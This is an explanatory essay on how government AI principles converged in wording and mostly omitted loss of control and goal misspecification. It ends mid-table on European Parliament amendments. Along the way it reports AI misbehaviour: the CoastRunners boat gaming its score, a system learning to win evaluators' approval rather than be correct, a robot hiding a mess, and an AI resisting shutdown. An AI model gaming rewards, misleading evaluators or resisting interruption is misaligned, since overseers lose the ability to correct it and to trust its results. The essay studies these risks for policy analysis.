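# How government AI principles came to share the same language, and why they left out loss of control

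## What government AI principles are, and what loss of control and goal misspecification mean

Government AI principles are short official texts that set out the values or rules artificial intelligence (AI) should respect. National ministries issue them, and so do government-appointed expert committees, defence departments and international bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies. Dozens appeared from 2016 onwards. They used much the same words, saying that AI should be trustworthy, human-centred, transparent, fair and accountable. Before 2023, few of them discussed the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems, or that a system might pursue a goal its makers never intended.

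*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) divides any policy into goals (what it should achieve), approaches (how to achieve it) and principles (the values to uphold in doing so). A national AI strategy usually has all three. A principles document consists mainly of values and includes little about money, deadlines or penalties.

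Most such texts are soft law, meaning governments expect states or firms to follow them but no court enforces them. Under OECD rules, a "Decision" legally binds every member that did not abstain, but the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a political commitment. Governments that sign up need only do their best to carry it out.

Technical standards are more specific than principles but, unlike laws, are generally voluntary. Engineers and industry bodies write them in enough detail that a firm can test a product against them. A legislature can still give a standard legal weight. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 40*, a high-risk system that conforms to a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Before that, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks the finished standard against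 the Act and submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A principle cannot give a firm the same assurance. The OECD text calls for "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", and engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a product supplies it.

### The main documents, 2016 to 2024

- April 2016: Japan proposes principles for AI research to the technology ministers of the G7.
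- October 2016: The White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.
- July 2017: A Japanese government conference issues draft guidelines for AI research and development.
- March 2018: The European Commission's standing ethics group publishes a statement on AI and robotics.
- March 2019: Japan adopts its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*.
- April 2019: The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group publishes *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.
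- May 2019: The OECD adopts its Recommendation, widely known as the OECD AI Principles.
- June 2019: G20 leaders welcome AI principles drawn from the OECD text.
- June 2019: A Chinese government expert committee issues governance principles for "new generation" AI.
- November 2019: Australia publishes its AI Ethics Principles.
- February 2020: The US Department of Defense adopts five ethical principles for AI.
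- October 2021: NATO publishes principles of responsible use alongside its AI strategy.
- November 2021: UNESCO's member states adopt a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
- October 2022: The White House publishes its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.
- October 2023: The G7 issues guiding principles for developers of advanced AI, under its Hiroshima process.
- November 2023: Twenty-eight countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration.
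- May 2024: The OECD revises its Recommendation.

### Loss of control and goal misspecification

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models) refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). A single model that its operators cannot reliably switch off would qualify. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by independent experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is stricter. It requires that one or more general-purpose systems be operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control".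 The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Some defence texts use the phrase much more narrowly, for one machine that its operator can no longer command.

The 2026 edition also separates active loss of control, in which systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making decisions themselves. A clause in an older document against over-reliance on machines therefore deals only with the passive kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the possibility of active loss of control in the early decades of computing. Experts still disagree about how likely it is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that systems will never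 become capable enough or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

Goal misspecification is a smaller and far more ordinary fault than loss of control. It occurs when a system's makers give it an objective that differs from what they want, and the system meets that objective without doing what they want. It is one source of misalignment, the general term for a mismatch between what a system tries to do and what people intend. Another source is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot.

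According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system with a misspecified goal could cause loss of control only if it also had the capability to undermine human control and operated in a setting that gave it the opportunity. But a misspecified goal is one reason a system might resist correction, so a drafter who had never considered misspecification would have had trouble seeing why control was a problem.

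### The boat race

The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). OpenAI was training programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Most people would take the point of CoastRunners to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a higher score would mean better racing, used the score as the reward, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

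The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. On average, it scored about 20 percent more than human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

A boat can score more by circling the lagoon than by completing the course. Suppose the course holds N targets worth p points each, and nothing else earns points, including finishing. A boat that runs the course once collects at most Np. Each lap of the lagoon earns 3p, so after k laps the circling boat has 3kp, and it is ahead once k is greater than N/3. With 30 targets, for example, the circling boat takes the lead on its eleventh lap, and every later lap widens the gap.

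DeepMind (2020) later explained the fault more generally, saying that rewarding the hits changed which strategy was best. Extra rewards along the way can do this unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, that means each position on the track has a fixed value Φ, and each move earns the boat Φ(new position) − Φ(old position). Over any closed loop, the boat's gains and losses would then cancel to zero, whereas each loop of the lagoon actually earned it 3p.

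The current OECD AI principles, which many governments have endorsed, cover fairness, privacy and transparency, but none of that language would have required anyone to catch the boat's behavior. The fairness language covers discrimination, equality and social justice, and the boat treated no group of people worse than another. The privacy language doesn't apply because the game involved no personal data. The transparency language calls for information about a system's capabilities and limitations and, where feasible, about the factors and logic behind its output, so that people harmed by the output can challenge it. OpenAI could have complied in full by publishing the scoring rule. A careful reader might then have noticed that scoring points was different from finishing the race, but the clause doesn't require anyone to check, and the boat would have kept circling. The AI Incident Database,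 a public catalogue of AI failures, files the case under system safety and failures, separately from discrimination and privacy.

The robustness clause, under which systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, comes closer. But the boat did better than a person on the measure the researchers had chosen, so the clause can help only once someone notices that the measure is wrong.

The remaining principle is human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person monitor a system, intervene in it or overrule it. The OECD text asks for a capacity for oversight and, in wording its members strengthened in 2024, for ways to override, repair or safely retire a system that shows "undesired behaviour". Oversight would have partly worked for the boat. Anyone watching the race would have seen a burning boat going round in circles and could have stopped it, and the boat had no means of resisting.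 But a manager who checked only the benchmark would have seen a program beating human players. Stopping the boat would also not have fixed the goal, because a program retrained on the same score would still have been rewarded for returning to the lagoon.

OpenAI suggested that people could take part earlier, by judging the program's runs as it learned, and thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. That is easy to believe for a boat race, but less so for tasks where people can't readily tell good work from bad. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. The system had learned to pursue the evaluators' approval, as the boat-racing program had pursued its score. An oversight clause therefore works well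 for faults that people can see and stop, but poorly when a system's errors look like successes to the people checking it.

### How policies spread

Political scientists have two easily confused terms for what happened to the language of AI principles: policy convergence and policy diffusion. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, use policy convergence to mean a result, the growing similarity of policies over time. Policy diffusion is a process in which one government's choice changes the likelihood that another will make the same choice. Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, insists that diffusion is about governments' dependence on one another, and that the spread of a policy is not enough to establish it.

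Policies usually spread between governments through learning, imitation, competition and pressure. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, found evidence of all four in the spread of smoking restrictions across the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They distinguish learning from imitation by comparing a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone burn a hand on it with a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. Similarly, a government may adopt a policy because it worked elsewhere or because it wants to resemble the government that adopted it.

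In 2018 and 2019, the drafters of AI principles could hardly learn, in the strict sense, from earlier texts, which were often only months old and whose effects nobody yet knew. A drafter could learn that ministers and companies had accepted a particular wording, which Gilardi would count as learning about political support, but not that the wording had made any AI system safer. Imitation fits those conditions better. Holzinger and Knill cite earlier research finding that organisations copy one another most when an innovation is poorly understood and its consequences are unclear.

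Competition works through money and markets, as when states cut taxes to keep firms from leaving. The preamble to the OECD text contains a trace of this in its hope of turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Pressure ranges from compulsion to embarrassment. American states lowered speed limits and raised drinking ages when the federal government threatened to withhold highway money. An international body applies milder pressure when it issues non-binding recommendations, reviews its members and ranks them, which Holzinger and Knill classify as communication rather than compulsion. Holzinger and Knill also describe networks of experts with shared beliefs who work out a common answer and take it back to their own countries. The expert groups behind several AI principles documents look much like these networks.

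### What counts as evidence of influence

Governments can also arrive at the same policy without any contact. Holzinger and Knill compare this to people who open their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. Resemblance alone is therefore not enough to show that one AI text influenced another. Three kinds of evidence can help, but they differ greatly in strength.

Identical wording is the strongest evidence of borrowing, provided the passage is long or unusual. In *Text as Policy* (2018), Linder, Desmarais and colleagues searched about 500,000 American state bills with an algorithm that biologists had developed for matching genetic sequences. High-scoring matches were a reliable sign that two bills proposed similar policies, and pairs of states that earlier research had identified as leader and follower shared more text than other pairs. The method's main weakness is boilerplate,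 the stock phrases that any bill contains, so the researchers gave less weight to common wording. Similarly, if two sets of AI principles both call for "transparency and accountability", that is almost no evidence of a shared source. But if a later text asked that systems be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned", the OECD's phrase, chance would be a poor explanation.

Even a perfect match between two texts may mislead readers about who copied whom. LSE (2015), a research blog at the London School of Economics, reported that Oklahoma's 2011 law on the justifiable use of force repeated whole passages of a model bill from ALEC, an American group that drafts legislation for states to adopt. Other states had borrowed from the same bill, so two state laws could match closely even if neither legislature had read the other's. Legislatures with less money for staff copied more text from earlier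 adopters, according to *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, a study of 12 policies across the 50 states. A small ministry with a few months to write AI principles is in a similar position.

An acknowledged source is weaker evidence that one text drew on another. The OECD records that the G20 drew its AI principles from the OECD Recommendation, and the wording of the two texts confirms this. But often a citation shows only that the drafters knew of a document. They may have added it at the end to lend authority to conclusions they had already reached. A missing citation also proves little, since official texts seldom give full references.

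Shared drafters are the weakest of the three. Someone who sits on two expert groups can carry ideas from one to the other, but may have stayed silent, lost the argument or changed their mind. The same is true of consultants, whom *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) lists among the "transfer agents" who carry policy ideas between governments. A consultant's contract with two governments is a reason to compare the two texts closely.

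Governments can use similar language without having influenced one another. Das and Guha studied the public registers in which governments list the AI systems they use, and found that the registers shared a core of descriptive fields but showed no significant sign of converging over time. They point out that such a core can arise because governments face the same administrative problems, because certain norms are already widespread, or because there are only so many categories for describing an AI system. "Fair", "transparent" and "accountable" were familiar words in data protection and public administration long before anyone wrote AI principles, so two committees could have chosen them independently.

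When two documents both leave out loss of control, the similarity is even harder to interpret, because there is no wording to compare and usually no source to cite. One drafting team may have copied the other's text, neither may have thought of the subject, or both may have considered it and decided to leave it out. Telling these explanations apart requires earlier drafts, meeting minutes or testimony from people who were involved.

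## How alike the documents are: what the counting studies found

Since 2018, several research teams have measured how alike AI documents are by collecting large numbers of them and counting how many mention each theme. The largest of the early counts was *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of ethics guidelines from around the world by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of ETH Zurich. It covered 84 documents, 88 percent of them published after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The researchers tagged every relevant passage and sorted the tags into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but transparency appeared in 73, and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half.

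Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared only 22 guidelines, but chose ones that tried to cover the whole field. He counted a theme only if a document gave it at least a paragraph, unless the document was so short that it consisted entirely of brief mentions. The themes that the two studies share came out like this:

| Theme | Jobin and colleagues, of 84 | Hagendorff, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
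| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 16 (73%) |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 68 (81%) | 18 (82%) |
| Responsibility or accountability | 60 (71%) | 17 (77%) |
| Safety and avoidance of harm | 60 (71%) | 16 (73%) |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 18 (82%) |

Some of the differences come from the counting rules. For example, Jobin and colleagues put explainability under transparency, while Hagendorff gave it its own row. The gap on privacy probably comes from the choice of documents. A text meant to cover everything will seldom skip privacy, but the 84 documents include narrower ones, such as a paper on gender inclusion. So a figure like "56 percent mention privacy" could be very different for another collection of documents.

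Later teams produced similar lists. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Fjeld and colleagues sorted 36 documents into eight themes, including privacy, accountability and "human control of technology". In *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2024, first posted in 2022), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues reviewed 200 documents. These came from 37 countries and dated from 2014 to 2022, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*. Corrêa and colleagues identified at least 17 recurring principles, and privacy, transparency and accountability were again among the most common.

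### The 74 national strategies

The newest count covers governments only. Faveri and Bhasin searched for national AI strategies in 205 countries and territories and found 95. They dropped those that were not publicly accessible or not in English, and analysed the remaining 74, published between 2017 and 2025. They first read the strategies to draw up a codebook of recurring ideas. Then they reread each strategy, copied every passage that matched a code into a spreadsheet, and recorded a 1 for each code the strategy contained and a 0 for each it lacked.

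Of the 74 strategies, 71 include support for national AI research and 68 include ethical AI use. Most governments also want to build national capacity (61) and become a leader in AI (59). Only 23 strategies include human rights as a goal. Respect for human dignity appears in fewer than 35, as does diversity and inclusion, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without commitments to match.

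The human rights figure counts only the 23 strategies that name rights as a goal, a code filed under becoming an AI leader. The codebook has a separate code for rights as a principle, so a strategy that lists human rights among its values but not its aims would be missing from the 23. The figure shows that few governments present rights as something their AI policy is meant to achieve, but the other 51 do not necessarily ignore them.

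A study of European budgets gives firmer support for the worry about ethics washing. *European Strategy on AI* (Foffano, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2020) searched the strategies of 15 EU countries for spending plans. Eleven gave usable figures, but only a few attached a sum to a social goal. Five governments said they wanted an ethics committee to supervise AI, but none gave details of the committee's resources.

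Faveri and Bhasin also report that strategies converged faster after 2020, but their evidence for this is weaker. They added up mentions of each theme by year of publication, and the number of strategies varies widely from year to year, with 18 in 2019 and 5 in 2022. A theme present in every strategy would therefore appear to drop from 18 mentions to 5. Percentages would not have helped much, as the researchers acknowledge, because with only three strategies in 2017, each one would move the figure by 33 points. The 74 strategies are clearly alike in their main themes, but it is harder to tell from these numbers whether they have become more alike.

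The researchers then compared national strategies with three regional ones. Of the three groups, African countries matched their regional strategy most closely. They shared the African Union's emphasis on growth, benefits to society, ethical use and data protection, and only two of their goals were missing from its strategy. EU members agreed with the European Commission on economic aims and regulation but put less weight on diversity and inclusion. Nordic and Baltic governments shared their region's broad ethical values but fewer of its practical plans.

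Faveri and Bhasin suggest that African governments with little capacity for AI policy used the continental strategy as a template. That is plausible, but a regional strategy can also come after the national ones. Their paper identifies the EU's regional strategy as a 2025 Commission plan. All 15 strategies that Foffano and colleagues studied had appeared by August 2020, so those governments can't have copied it. The governments may well have followed the Commission's 2018 plan, in which the Commission asked them to write national strategies.

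### Did anyone count AGI or loss of control?

Only one of these studies is known to have had a category for the subject. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 sets of principles on ten topics. One topic covered both artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can, and superintelligence, which would go beyond AGI.

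Zeng and colleagues chose a few keywords for each topic by hand, then used a program to find related words. The program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers calculated from the word's use in a large body of news text. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v, or u·v / (|u||v|), which is close to 1 for words used in similar ways. For each keyword, the researchers went down the ranked list of similar words and stopped at the first whose meaning was obviously different. They counted a document as covering a topic if it contained even one word from the resulting list.

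By this measure, most of the 27 documents did not cover AGI or superintelligence. The researchers showed the counts as colours in a chart and gave no total in the text, but between one and 13 documents must have covered the topic, because most did not and one document covered all ten topics. Only four of the 27 came from governments or parliaments (two from Japan, one from the House of Lords and one from the European Commission's ethics group), too few to say much about governments in general.

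The keywords also make the result hard to interpret. "Human control", "controllable" and "under control" were keywords for safety, so a document that called for a way to stop a runaway system without using the words "AGI" or "superintelligence" would have counted only under safety. A document that mentioned superintelligence only to dismiss it would have counted as covering the subject.

Hagendorff's table had no row for AGI, but in the first version of his paper (2019) he called it the most striking omission that none of the 21 guidelines then in his sample discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats". That was too strong. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) reports that the Beijing AI Principles, which were in his sample, call for long-term policies on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. The sample also included OpenAI's Charter, which is entirely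 about AGI, and the Asilomar AI Principles, published in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Zeng and colleagues noted that the Asilomar principles treat an advanced system's ability to improve itself as a reason for great caution.

Hagendorff had a rule against counting isolated mentions, but it doesn't explain the mistake, because he made an exception for very short texts and, by his own figures, each of these three documents is under 800 words long. A better defence is that he was looking for malevolent AI, and a document can discuss AGI without imagining malice. But in the version published in 2020, he wrote simply that the guidelines do not discuss AGI. By then he had also come to think that the omission could be justified, since AGI was "purely speculative", although he added that guidelines could discuss whether to prohibit some research in the area.

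Jobin and colleagues had no category for AGI, long-term risk or loss of control. Their article mentions alignment once, as one of several ways of doing good with AI, and cites two documents for it, one from Dubai's government and one from IEEE, an engineers' association. Under harm, they listed discrimination, invasion of privacy and bodily injury, followed by rarer concerns such as the loss of skills and the risk that technology might outpace regulation, but not loss of control. This omission doesn't show that the documents ignored loss of control, even though the list is detailed enough to include worries that only one or two documents raised. OpenAI's Charter and the Asilomar Principles were among the 84 documents, and the article cites the Charter on concentrated power and the Asilomar text on deliberate misuse without reporting what either says about more advanced AI. Since the researchers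 left out what the Charter says about AGI, its main subject, they could also have left out a sentence or two on loss of control in a government text.

Faveri and Bhasin's codebook, which they publish in full, has no code for AGI, loss of control or alignment either. The closest entries are "Safe and Responsible AI", "Ensure Safety and Security" and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks". A code for emerging challenges has two subdivisions, changes in the labour market and changes in society. This absence is slightly stronger evidence than the others, because the researchers built the codebook from ideas that recurred in the strategies. If 20 or 30 governments had written about losing control of AI, the researchers would probably have created a code for it, but they could easily have filed passages from only three or four under "Safe and Responsible AI". They copied out the text behind each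 code, so someone with their spreadsheet could check.

None of the eight themes in Fjeld and colleagues' study was AGI or long-term risk. Corrêa and colleagues made their database of 200 documents public, so it could be searched directly for these subjects. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reviewed statements of AI principles and found that few expressed caution about dangerous capabilities or paid attention to future AI systems. Together with Zeng and colleagues' result, this is reasonable evidence that the concern was rare. It doesn't support Hagendorff's claim that the concern was absent, or show how many of the exceptions were government texts.

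### What theme counts can't show

Two documents can share a theme in name but make different commitments. Zeng and colleagues found that "race" meant an arms race in the Asilomar Principles and a person's ethnicity in a trade union federation's list. "Self-improvement" could refer to a feared capability of AI systems or to something the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asked of its own members. Jobin and colleagues found the same problem with transparency, the most common principle. Depending on the document, it could require disclosing source code, the use of data, a system's limitations or the money invested in it. Documents that called for accountability differed on whether to hold developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry accountable.

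The ambiguity that matters most for loss of control is in the phrase "human control". Fjeld and colleagues described their theme of that name as a requirement that important decisions remain subject to human review. For example, someone refused a loan by a computer might be able to ask a person to reconsider. The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which a civil society coalition called the Public Voice issued in 2018, use the phrase differently, in a clause that obliges an institution to terminate an AI system if human control of it is no longer possible. A separate clause gives people the right to a final decision by a human being.

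A right of appeal is meant for a system that works but sometimes makes a wrong decision about a person. A duty to shut a system down applies even if it has made no decision about anyone. In the boat race, somebody could have stopped the boat even though there was no decision to appeal. Counting both clauses as "human control" would make documents seem to agree on control when some of them provided only for appeals.

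Hagendorff's table has a similar row, "human oversight, control, auditing", which lists 12 documents. In the 2019 version, these include the Asilomar Principles, OpenAI's Charter, and a set of principles for accountable algorithms written by researchers concerned with fairness, so the 12 documents can't be read as 12 provisions for stopping a system.

The samples are limited by language and geography. Hagendorff used only guidelines in English. Jobin and colleagues read English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and Corrêa and colleagues used documents available in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish. Chinese and Japanese documents could enter these samples only in translation. Faveri and Bhasin say that they excluded 11 strategies because they had no English text, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as written in other languages, six of them from Latin America.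 The United States and Britain produced 34 of Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents, and no African or South American country produced any.

The way researchers find documents can also make the documents look more alike. Jobin and colleagues found 17 of their 84 by following citations in documents they already had. Texts that cite one another are more likely to share ideas, so that part of the sample may be more uniform than AI guidelines in general. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* points out that scholars who compared guidelines were mainly looking for common ground. A researcher sorting hundreds of passages into a dozen shared principles has little reason to keep a separate category for an idea that appears only twice.

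Detecting borrowing requires a search for matching passages, like the one Linder and colleagues ran on American bills. Jobin and colleagues, Hagendorff, and Faveri and Bhasin counted themes instead, so their studies can't show whether one document borrowed from another. Zeng and colleagues came closer to studying the wording, but their program compared single words, and two documents can use nearly all the same words without having a sentence in common.

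### What else the documents left out

Researchers found several subjects missing besides loss of control. Jobin and colleagues were most concerned that so few documents mentioned sustainability, which appeared in 14 of 84, and solidarity, which appeared in 6, usually in relation to people who might lose their jobs. They thought the neglect of sustainability particularly serious because AI uses so much energy. Hagendorff found only two guidelines that dealt with the hidden social and environmental harms of AI, such as those from electronic waste, mining and the use of low-paid workers to label data.

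His list of omissions is the longest. Hardly any guideline discussed political abuse of AI through propaganda, deepfakes or election fraud, and only two addressed democratic control of the technology. None discussed how far companies fund university research on AI, or examined in detail where automated decisions are better or worse than human ones. Machine consciousness was also missing, which he considered as excusable as the omission of AGI. He also warned that the choice of sample can create omissions. He had excluded guidelines on robots, for instance, so the rest naturally said little about them.

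Very few of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues studied valued truthfulness, intellectual property or children's rights, according to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*. Within about a year of the last document, chatbots that invented facts had made truthfulness hard to ignore, and companies that trained models on copyrighted work had done the same for intellectual property. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* found that industry left the coming shock to jobs, the regulation of AI and environmental sustainability out of its principles, while governments said too little in theirs about geopolitics and international cooperation.

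These documents are short and leave out many subjects, so if one doesn't mention loss of control, that needn't mean anyone objected to including it. A government may also cover a subject elsewhere. Faveri and Bhasin found national security among the goals of only 15 of the 74 strategies, and suggest this may be because many governments cover it in separate security strategies, as Canada does with military AI.

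## Governments that raised control early, 2016 to 2021

Most AI principles left out loss of control, although some people in government knew of the idea. Between 2016 and 2021, officials or legislators in Japan, the United States, the European Parliament, California and Britain included it, or a similar idea, in official texts, as did a government-backed academy in Beijing. These ranged from plain descriptions of the danger to bare mentions. None of the texts was binding, and the most common request was for more research.

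### Japan's principle of controllability

When the G7's technology ministers met in Takamatsu in April 2016, Sanae Takaichi, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, proposed that the G7 lead an international discussion of guidelines for AI research and development. Her ministry's one-page handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, listed eight proposed principles. Most covered familiar subjects such as transparency, privacy and accountability, but the third was "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". The ministry cited the OECD's older guidelines on privacy and security as precedents.

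The handout did not explain why people might lose control, but a newspaper article had given a reason two weeks before the meeting. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported from Tokyo that some experts expected AI to surpass the human brain by 2045, and that a growing number of people wanted safeguards against AI programs running out of control and harming humans. The newspaper expected Japan's principles to require that people could stop a runaway program in an emergency and "correct wrong trains of thought". It also reported a forecast by the ministry's expert panel that AI would be worth 121 trillion yen (then about $1.1 trillion) to Japan around 2045.

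The Nation described the eight principles as rules that developers would have to obey. *Towards AI Network Society*, a set of slides by the ministry official Tsuchiya (2018), reports that Takaichi asked only for a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework". The other countries agreed to her proposal, which committed them to discussing guidelines but not to the eight principles.

The ministry then turned the list into a fuller text. *Draft Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Guidelines for International Discussions* (2018), an account of the process by the law professor Kozuka, describes an expert conference of 34 members and four advisers that met from October 2016 to May 2017. The ministry announced the result that July in its *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The experts had added a principle on making AI systems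 work with one another, which brought the total to nine. Controllability was still a separate principle, and according to Kozuka it encouraged developers to test a system before putting it to use. The accompanying comments suggested human supervision and countermeasures such as shutting the system down or cutting it off from the network.

The wording had become softer, however. The 2016 principle was about "ensuring" controllability, while under the 2017 version, as Tsuchiya summarised it, developers should "pay attention to" it. The experts softened the wording on transparency in the same way, so they were probably not singling out control. They had also adopted a general aim of avoiding "excessive burden on developers". Kozuka found nothing in the guidelines about enforcement, and suggested that they might be meant as a safe harbour for developers, so that a firm that followed them could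 show it had acted in good faith.

Japan promoted the draft abroad, but it had little effect on how other governments wrote about control. In September 2017 the G7's ministers met again, in Turin, and declared a shared "vision of human-centric A.I." They mentioned the Japanese guidelines as one example of an exchange of views, but the passages Tsuchiya quotes from their declaration do not mention control. A month later, two members of the Japanese conference presented the draft in Paris, at an event the ministry organised with the OECD. The OECD's 2019 principles have no separate principle of controllability.

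In April 2018 Japan's Cabinet Office set up a study group to write principles for the whole government, and the group received the ministry's guidelines as material. Kozuka expected it to produce a more or less similar set of rules. But none of the seven principles in the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which Japan adopted in March 2019, has controllability as its heading.

### What the White House heard, and what it decided

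American officials heard the concern in far more technical detail. In 2016 the White House's science office held public workshops, including one on safety and control, and invited written comments. It received 161 responses and published them that September. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the long-term safety of AI, collected extracts in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). MIRI picked responses that dealt with safety or the long term, so the extracts show what arguments officials received but not how common each one was.

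The philosopher Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent in four research problems:

- **Interruptibility.** A system that tries to maximise its future reward will get less of it if someone switches it off, so it has an incentive to resist. Researchers need a way to remove that incentive.
- **Reward hacking.** An algorithm may take its objective too literally, for example by causing problems so that it can earn a reward for solving them.
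- **Value learning.** People find it hard to write down exactly what they want. A system might instead work out their preferences from what they do, even though people aren't perfectly rational.
- **Scalable oversight.** An algorithm should still behave as intended when people can give it little or no feedback.

The first is a direct route to loss of control. The second is goal misspecification, and OpenAI's boat became the standard example of it three months after the White House published the comments. Companies raised these problems too. X, the research laboratory Google founded, endorsed a similar list and gave the example of a cleaning robot that covers up a mess to avoid cleaning it. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public money to study how systems could learn what people want, so that researchers could start early rather than react to serious problems later.

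Others told the White House not to worry. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient, whereas AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". That doesn't answer Bostrom's point, because a robot can hide a mess without having a will of its own, while staying within parameters that its makers got wrong. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, made the better argument that officials should not speak as if the risk of a runaway AI were known, because nobody could put a number on it.

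The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. But it also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, because AI can make decisions faster and on a larger scale than people can monitor, as already happened in high-speed trading. It wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of these decisions in some settings so that people could keep control. So in 2016 officials could have taken loss of control seriously without believing in superintelligence.

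The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. The report described the danger that a sufficiently intelligent system might design better systems, which would design still better ones, until people could no longer understand or control them. This could leave "humans no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The council's technology committee concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

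The first of the committee's two reasons was that AGI was far off. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AGI was at least decades away, and the covering letter called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. But the report also cites a survey in which half of AI researchers thought AGI at least 50 percent likely by 2040, and those researchers could hardly have called it very unlikely by 2036. The committee did warn that such predictions were highly uncertain, and a footnote gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away.

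The committee's other reason was that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the government could best prepare for extreme risks by working on the security, privacy and safety problems it already had. This is plausible for much of safety engineering, since a method for making a system robust is useful either way. It is less plausible for interruptibility, because few people would study how to stop a machine from resisting its off switch unless they thought a machine might one day resist. The committee partly allowed for this by recommending research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they pose.

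It also said the government should watch for signs that AGI was getting closer. Researchers at the workshops had suggested some milestones, such as a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning tasks as well as a person. Barack Obama made a similar case in an interview with *Wired*, saying that good benchmarks would let a later generation see general intelligence coming and "figure it out".

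MIRI called the report very promising, but the computer scientist Bill Hibbard was less pleased. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) pointed out that the report compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. He suspected that its writers knew the comparison was an underestimate and chose it to avoid alarming the public.

EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes the report's conclusion that practitioners must ensure AI systems are "governable". In 2020 the Pentagon used the same word to name one of its five AI principles, though a single shared word is weak evidence of borrowing.

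### The sentence that the European Parliament cut

The European Parliament's drafts survive, so readers can follow one sentence about loss of control from its first version to its last. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution asking the European Commission for laws on robots, mainly on who should pay when a robot causes harm. Her draft report with *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016) opened with recitals, the "whereas" clauses in which a parliament gives its reasons. In one recital, she wrote that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades. If people had not prepared, this could challenge humanity's "capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps its capacity to "ensure the survival of the species".

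Members of the Legal Affairs Committee then proposed amendments, which the European Parliament published in October 2016. Five concerned this sentence:

| Proposed by | Change |
|---|---|
| Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg | Delete the sentence |
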